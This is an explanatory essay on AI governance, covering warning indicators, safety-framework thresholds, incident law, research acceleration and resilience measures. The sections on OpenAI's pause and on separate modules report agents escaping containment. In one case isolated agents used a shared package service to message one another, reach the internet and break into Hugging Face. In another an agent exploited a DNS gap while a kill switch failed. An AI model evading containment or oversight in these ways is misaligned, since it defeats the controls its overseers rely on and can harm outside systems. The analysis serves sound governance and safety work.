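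## Warning indicators in AI governance

Dependence builds up among the people who use AI, but most of the indicators in AI governance concern the models themselves. They fall into five groups:

| What people watch | Failure it should precede | Likely lead time | Usual trigger | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Someone misuses the ability, or people lose control of the model | Weeks or months between test and release, less if staff already use the model | A capability level in the developer's own policy | Developer |
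| Failures in tests | The same failure in real use | Days to months | Rarely a number | Developer |
| Incidents | More or worse incidents of the same kind | None for the first victims, perhaps months for others | A legal definition of serious harm | Developer reports, regulator responds |
| Pace of AI research | Safeguards fall behind new models | Months | A multiple of past speed | Developer |
| Concentration and use | Many services fail at once | Years | No agreed value | Regulators and large customers |

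Nobody has measured these lead times, so they are rough estimates based on how each indicator works. Models that detect a test may behave better in it than in real use, which would make any indicator that relies on tests less reliable.

### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

Many developers publish a safety framework that describes which abilities they would consider dangerous and what they would do if a model had them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It looked for paired thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The risk indicator measures danger, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack, while the control indicator measures protection, such as how often people get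 around the model's safeguards. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own, and the company should stop if it cannot achieve this.

Few policies set numerical thresholds for risk indicators or safeguards. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds on risk indicators, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10 per cent for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18, although a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

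If a threshold has no number, a company can decide what it means after seeing the result. If a model raised the share of novices who could complete a dangerous laboratory task from 10 to 18 per cent, one manager could call that meaningful uplift and another could disagree, and both would be following the policy.

OpenAI's policy is a partial exception. One of its thresholds is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Outsiders with the right data could check this, but waiting to confirm that the pace is sustained reduces lead time. At five times the 2024 pace, a three-month wait would allow 15 months' worth of progress before the company had to act.

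Infrequent testing also shortens the lead time. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for committing to a regular schedule of tests. The danger can grow even if the model stays the same, for example if attackers become more skilled. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring such changes.

Companies can also change or remove their thresholds. xAI's draft policy set specific thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. If several companies have such a clause, one careless developer can give all of them grounds to consider weaker safeguards.

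These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. A company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything, and another could score poorly because its good procedures are unpublished. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic, which came first, has replaced its policy since the assessment.

Even precise thresholds would need reliable measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Mengesha points out that the triggers are internal to each company and separate for each type of hazard. For example, no trigger covers a model that copies itself out of the laboratory but fails to improve itself. A trigger in an AI company's policy also does not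 commit a power company or a ministry to act.

### Legal duties and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but it gives good early warning because developers plan it in advance. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that they will reach it.

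Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A Californian law, SB 53, makes large developers publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to keep successful attacks on its safeguards below 1 per cent.

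Incident reporting usually starts after the harm. Under the EU code, a developer has 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the kind of harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports can protect other users of the same model if someone passes the information on.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of the two laws that found the same gaps in both. Neither requires companies to report near misses, and neither has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If the law required a report only when ten people were harmed at once, a faulty model could harm five people at each of 40 hospitals, 200 in total, without any hospital having to report it.

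In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of near misses in which AI agents acted against real systems and people without permission during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. These accounts are more informative than a count of minor errors because the agents had got past some real defences.

Incident counts are harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. If AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent. Part of the rise could also be due to people becoming more willing to report incidents, as in the benefits office.

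### Gaps between countries

Governments are better at watching for danger than at responding to it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries had prepared by the end of August:

| Capacity | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
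| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Limiting what deployed systems may do | About a fifth |

At most about a quarter of the 24 countries can therefore have stable arrangements for both monitoring risks and reporting incidents. The gap in cross-border notification may matter even more, since a faulty model can be in use in many countries at once. Under 30 per cent of the countries, or seven at most, have stable arrangements for such notification. If a warning passes reliably between two countries only if both have them, it could do so between at most 21 of the 276 possible pairs, or about 8 per cent.

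High-income countries were better prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries had made progress on monitoring but were weaker on assigning responsibility, while the poorest group had particular gaps in technical testing. That group contained only three countries, so its results are weak evidence about poorer countries in general. The assessment also relied on public information, which excludes confidential arrangements.

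Schwab and colleagues found a similar weakness in the law across 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. Earlier warnings would be of little use to these bodies unless somebody else had agreed to act.

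### Observed and expected acceleration

If AI speeds up AI research, new models could arrive faster than people can test them and build safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In August 2026 the company published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

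METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

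METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on released and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

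The interval extends well above and below 2. If we treat it as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic would not need to know whether it is before acting. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than about 40 per cent of what it would save if the company has crossed the threshold.

The choice of method adds to the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

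The estimate also depends on which causes of the acceleration are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone increased the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's recent pace is about 3.6 times that of the whole field before April 2024.

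On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones, though its policy allows either basis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

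Waiting to observe a crossing delays the warning. If the pace of research doubled overnight, a company that measured its average pace over the past 12 months would see only a 1.5-fold increase after six months. It would see the full doubling after a year, when it had already made two years' worth of progress. Forecasting a crossing can give people time to prepare, but outsiders have to trust the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

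Public data are a poor substitute for internal data. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Staff surveys have not solved this problem either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. A regulator who wanted to use the pace of research as a warning would therefore need access to internal models and records.

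### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

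perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so each limit would be a minimum.

Perplexity is an attractive indicator because it offers a long lead time. It is another way of expressing training error, which developers can estimate before training a model. However, it does not show which abilities the model will gain.

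Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks.

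A developer could game a perplexity measure by mixing a model's predictions with random guessing, so that 90 per cent of each probability came from the model and the rest was spread evenly over 100,000 words. The probability of a typical correct word would fall by about a tenth and perplexity would rise by about 11 per cent, making the model look less capable than it is. The model's first choice of word would not change, so anyone who used only its first choices would get identical text.

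An auditor with access to the model could detect that trick. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it produces real improvements that may not lower perplexity. It could make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it any better at predicting text. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity might have missed much of that acceleration.

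OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and any limit would slow some developers more than others, so neither is a neutral judge. Still, Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities, because developers would gain less from gaming it if it only determined when a test took place.

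### Three recommendations for connected systems

Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators intervene early and at scale, adapt their rules as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

Kolt and colleagues argue for early intervention by analogy with pandemics. Closing borders can be justified while an infection is rare, even though the evidence is weak. Once the infection has spread widely, the evidence is better but closing borders achieves less. Similarly, a regulator may need to act on a flaw in a popular stock-trading tool before most of the losses have occurred. The action must also reach everyone who uses the tool. Kolt and colleagues accept that this may require automated oversight, despite its risks, because people could not check so many systems by hand. An automated overseer built on the same model as the tool could share its flaw, so regulators would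 need to check that the two used different models.

Kolt and colleagues observe that major AI rules allow for adaptation but do not specify what information should prompt it. It is unclear, for example, what evidence would lead the EU to add a system to its list of high-risk uses. They see some advantage in this, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. A regulator could still limit delay by deciding in advance what evidence will start a review, without deciding the outcome.

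Their least developed recommendation is to set thresholds that trigger a response in time. They give no numbers, but their argument implies that a threshold should depend on how far a failure could spread as well as how likely it is. A flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing harm deserves more urgent attention in a model that runs 1,000 services than in one that runs a single service.

### A bank-style system for AI

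*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis to the AI systems that developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to expert groups with plans already prepared. Three metrics would determine how strict the safeguards on each system had to be.

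Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the sector. R is its reach, on the same scale, relative to the most widely deployed system.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, weighted by the testers' independence and by their access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks.

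Mehta's worked example is Model X, a research agent with about 400 internal users. C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is 0.70 and R is 0.15, so ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values, which give an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

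The hours of testing look like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing, and Model X has had fewer. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

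Mehta describes the thresholds and access weights as illustrative, and small changes to them can reverse a result. If the internal team's independence counted for 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass. Mehta also attributes Model X's place in the strictest tier to partial disclosure. But even if the developer proved that A was exactly 0.70, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10²⁵ at the upper value for reach, which is still above the limit, so the developer would also have to reduce the uncertainty about reach.

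A more basic problem is that autonomy and reach are defined relative to the rest of the sector. If another company deployed a model twice as widely as any before it, R for Model X would halve, its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without having changed.

The same problem affects Mehta's proposed counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap, an index based on how quickly total ECAR grows across the largest developers. If every model became twice as autonomous at once, every A would stay the same, so the total would not rise. The index also includes results from tests of dangerous abilities, which might detect the change. Fixed scales for A and R would solve the problem more directly.

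The formula can also understate the danger of isolated models, since a fully isolated model has an R near zero. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models. This minimum should not be tiny, because agents acted against real systems during tests in July 2026.

Mehta expects developers to game the metrics, as banks have gamed measures of risk. The new banking rules prevent a bank's own model from reducing its measured risk below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests a similar minimum for ECAR, based on standard tables, with outside audits of the scores. Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banking is limited, because AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market that constantly prices a developer's risk. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no equivalent exists for a misaligned system that has spread. The proposal is therefore best treated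 as a plan for collecting measurements, and regulators would have to test the metrics in exercises before relying on any threshold.

### Whether slowing down could be a signal

Model capability scores cannot show critical slowing down, because they have no stable state to return to. They keep rising as developers release new models, so high autocorrelation would only reflect that trend.

Even a measure that returns to normal can have too short a history to reveal a loss of resilience. In the earlier example, detecting a moderate loss took about 170 records in each of two windows. If a developer replaces its model every 90 days, all 340 records have to fit in that time, at about one every six hours. For the example's figures to apply at that spacing, a healthy system would have to recover halfway from a disturbance in about two hours. Trust in AI and the quality of human checking probably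 recover more slowly than that.

The computer service that runs an AI model could recover from small surges in demand quickly enough for its recovery time to be used as a warning indicator. When a service slows down, users' software may resend requests, which adds to the load and slows the service further. The service could therefore stay overloaded after the original surge has passed. Its operator could measure how long response times take to settle after small surges, and check whether that time grows as regular demand rises. An increase could warn of an outage, but not of a dangerous new ability in the model. The operator would have to remove daily and weekly cycles from the data and start a new baseline after each major update.

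Incident data would need even more care, because growing counts can create a false signal, as in the example of the Pueblo timbers. The AI Incident Database lists an average of about 19 incidents a month for 2024 and 30 for 2025. Under that example's assumptions, this growth alone would raise the measured autocorrelation from 0.32 to 0.37 and more than double the variance. Even after correcting for the growth, an analyst would need several years of reports collected under the same rules and from a similar range of AI uses.

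## Preparing for failures that no indicator predicts

Some failures will come without a usable warning because the shock is sudden, the records are too short or nobody measured the right thing. Several protective measures work without a forecast, but people have to keep paying for them even if the failure never comes, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Spare capacity and backups

Spare capacity lets a system absorb extra load. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to finish a case is 1/(1 − u) times the time the work takes, where u is the share of capacity in use. If the benefits office uses 80 per cent of its capacity, a case takes on average 5 times as long as the work, and at 95 per cent it takes 20 times as long. If claims then rise by 4 per cent, the multiples become 6 and 83. Running at 80 per cent rather than 95 requires about 19 per cent more staff for the same caseload,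 which is hard to defend in a quiet year.

Spare capacity protects only against a shortage of what is held in reserve. Grid operators in continental Europe keep about 3,000 MW of power in reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large generating units. That reserve could not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, because the problem was excess voltage.

A backup is a complete spare. If two backups each fail 1 per cent of the time, and independently, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. Now add a shared fault, such as a bad software update, with a 0.5 per cent chance of disabling both. The chance of losing both becomes

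0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

or about once in 200. A third backup with the same shared fault would barely change that figure, while halving the chance of the shared fault would almost halve it.

When an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami then flooded the site and left only one of them working. That generator used air cooling instead of seawater, and its electrical panels stayed dry. It kept two of the plant's six reactors cool.

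### Different suppliers and separate modules

Products from different suppliers can still fail together, as the earlier example of five AI models showed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and co-authors reported a similar problem in language models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Customers who use several models also have to test and secure each one.

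Another approach is to divide a system into modules with few links between them, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread to the rest. Luis Gilarranz and colleagues tested this in 2017 with springtails, tiny soil animals, living in networks of linked containers. When the researchers disturbed one population, the modular structure limited how far the effects spread. In their computer model, however, more modular networks supported fewer animals when there was no disturbance.

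A forgotten shared component can undo the separation between systems. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated all had access to one internal service for software packages. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), they used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of every service the agents could write to might have revealed this route, which a plan of the intended barriers would not have shown.

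### Circuit breakers in markets

An automatic halt stops a system when a measured value passes a limit. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with these halts, which they call circuit breakers and which American exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash. Under current rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The pause gives traders time to check the news and find money to buy.

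American share prices collapsed within minutes on 6 May 2010. An automatic system paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, which seems to have helped, as the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, some to a cent. A halt in one market may therefore do little for connected markets.

Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop. A trader who must sell today may hurry when a halt is near, because the halt could prevent the sale. Each hurried sale brings the halt closer, which gives others a reason to hurry too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

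China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day. On 7 January it hit the second limit within minutes of reopening, after less than 20 minutes of trading in total, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. But the market was already falling for other reasons, so the case does not show how much the rule added to the fall.

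More careful evidence is mixed. David Cho and co-authors studied minute-by-minute prices in Taiwan, where shares could not move more than a set percentage in a day. They reported in 2003 that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, where a rush to sell would appear. In March 2020 American trading stopped four times when the market fell to the 7 per cent limit, and on none of those days did it reach the 13 per cent limit. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but the exchanges were not neutral because they were judging their own rules.

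The American limits are 6 percentage points apart and the Chinese ones were 2 apart, so American traders had more room to calm down before the next halt. The benefits office could face a similar rush. If staff knew that they would lose the AI tool when their catch rate fell to 80 per cent, they might hurry files through at 81.

### OpenAI's pause

The incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 shows that a shutdown can fail even when detection works. On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, a research agent found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses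 training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but did not.

Detection therefore took at most 15 of about 168 minutes, and a faster alarm would have made little difference. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

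OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a fresh run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what has changed since. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the most advanced models now train without a live internet connection, behind three barriers. One limits what each model may do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and a third cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, its work should stop automatically.

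OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no working stop function. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, so if staff had used the full 30 minutes on 20 September, the run would still have lasted about three-quarters of an hour.

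These safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Because a fault in Control Room stops research, a few false halts could tempt staff to look for ways round it. Stopping research mainly delays the company's work, but stopping a model that a hospital relies on could harm patients, so such a model needs a fallback before it gets a halt switch.

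Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six evaluators will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The evaluators may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

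In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the assessors' access to OpenAI is too narrow. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

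Assessors could verify the 35-second claim without reading any messages, by ordering halts at times they choose and recording when the last output appears. If n such drills all succeed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty successes would put that limit at about 10 per cent, and 300 at about 1 per cent. OpenAI could publish the results without revealing anything about its models.

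### Stress tests, manual fallback and recovery

A stress test checks whether a system would survive a specified disaster. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a deep recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. Many economists credit the exercise with helping to restore confidence, because regulators published the results and the government promised to provide capital if investors would not. The main Irish banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, but Ireland needed an international rescue four months later. A test that uses a mild scenario can therefore do harm by falsely reassuring people.

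Tests can also cause accidents, so a test of something dangerous needs at least as much containment as normal operation. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of how it would cope with a power cut. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability.

When a system stops, people may have to do its work by hand. After a cyberattack in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched some plants to manual operation, and retired workers came back to help colleagues who had never worked that way. A company can't count on retired workers for long. Staff who delegate a task to a system lose the skill to do it, so a manual fallback needs regular practice, which slows ordinary work.

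A benefits office that decides claims with an AI tool also needs a plan for the backlog after an outage. Suppose it receives 400 claims a day and can decide all of them with the tool but only 150 without it. A three-day outage leaves 750 undecided claims. If staff can decide at most 430 a day once the tool is back, they reduce the backlog by 30 a day and need 25 working days to clear it. The office should decide beforehand which claims come first, so that families without money for food don't wait five weeks.

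Recovery plans often fail when people first try them. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores software code, accidentally deleted data from its main database. Staff then found that none of the company's five backup and copying methods was working reliably. They restored the service from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier. A practice restoration would have revealed the problem, though it would have taken some staff time and perhaps interrupted the service briefly.

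### Resilience or prevention

Most of these measures limit damage rather than prevent the first failure, and some researchers think AI policy gives them too little attention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They see institutions as an important source of stability during that change, but in need of serious reform. They regard alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend, as one defence among many.

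The neglect seems real, since the World Internet Conference found more countries ready to monitor risks than to respond to incidents. But Kapoor and colleagues have a stake in the argument, because they made it while launching a research organisation to work on these problems.

Prevention can also make a society less resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave everyone dependent on the same few models.

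The main reply is that some harms spread too fast to contain or cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, or undo the deaths from an engineered disease. A measure that halves the chance of a disaster reduces the expected loss as much as one that halves the damage. But if 90 per cent of the damage happens before anyone can respond, even a perfect response can prevent only the other 10 per cent.

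Computer worms can leave very little time to respond. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, an outbreak would grow about 17-fold in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs. Slammer reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slow organisational change does not protect against such attacks, because an attacker does not have to wait for anyone to adopt anything. Microsoft had issued a patch six months before Slammer, and machines with the patch were safe whether or not anyone had forecast the attack.

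This is a strong argument for putting prevention first where harm is fast or permanent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for example, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But OpenAI concedes that these documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and its containment failed in both July and September. Most AI failures, such as an outage or a batch of wrongly refused benefits, are partly reversible, and faster recovery may be the better investment for those. Kapoor and colleagues ask for a broad portfolio of defences, so the disagreement is about priorities and money.

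### Matching measures to failures

No single measure covers every kind of failure:

| Measure | Most useful against | Little use against |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Surges in demand, loss of part of a system | A fault that stops everything |
| Backups | Failure of one part | A fault that the backups share |
| Different suppliers and models | A fault in one supplier's product | An attack that works on all of them |
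| Separate modules | Failure that spreads from part to part | Failure that starts everywhere at once |
| Automatic halt | Fast harm that ends when the system stops | Harm that has already escaped |
| Stress test | Weaknesses that somebody can imagine | Events outside the scenario |
| Manual fallback and rehearsed recovery | Outages and reversible damage | Permanent harm |

A benefits office that relies on one AI model should probably start by preparing to process claims by hand, because that works whatever causes an outage. A laboratory training a model that can hack other companies should start by isolating the model from outside systems and making sure it can be halted, because the laboratory may be unable to undo what the model does there.

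Governments can require such measures where companies would not pay for them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* for a resilience agenda because AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, is a partial model. It requires them to keep a register of their technology suppliers, test their systems and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. Extending these requirements to hospitals and benefits offices would show regulators how many of these institutions rely on the same AI model, and how many plan to move to the same alternative.

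Other proposals concern the response to an incident. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats, and for federal incident plans to cover AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to make developers, hosting companies and users secure the systems they control, and to address long-standing problems such as underfunded maintenance and recovery. OpenAI would gain from some of these measures, since it also wants governments to give defenders advanced AI, but maintenance and recovery need funding regardless of whose models the defenders use.
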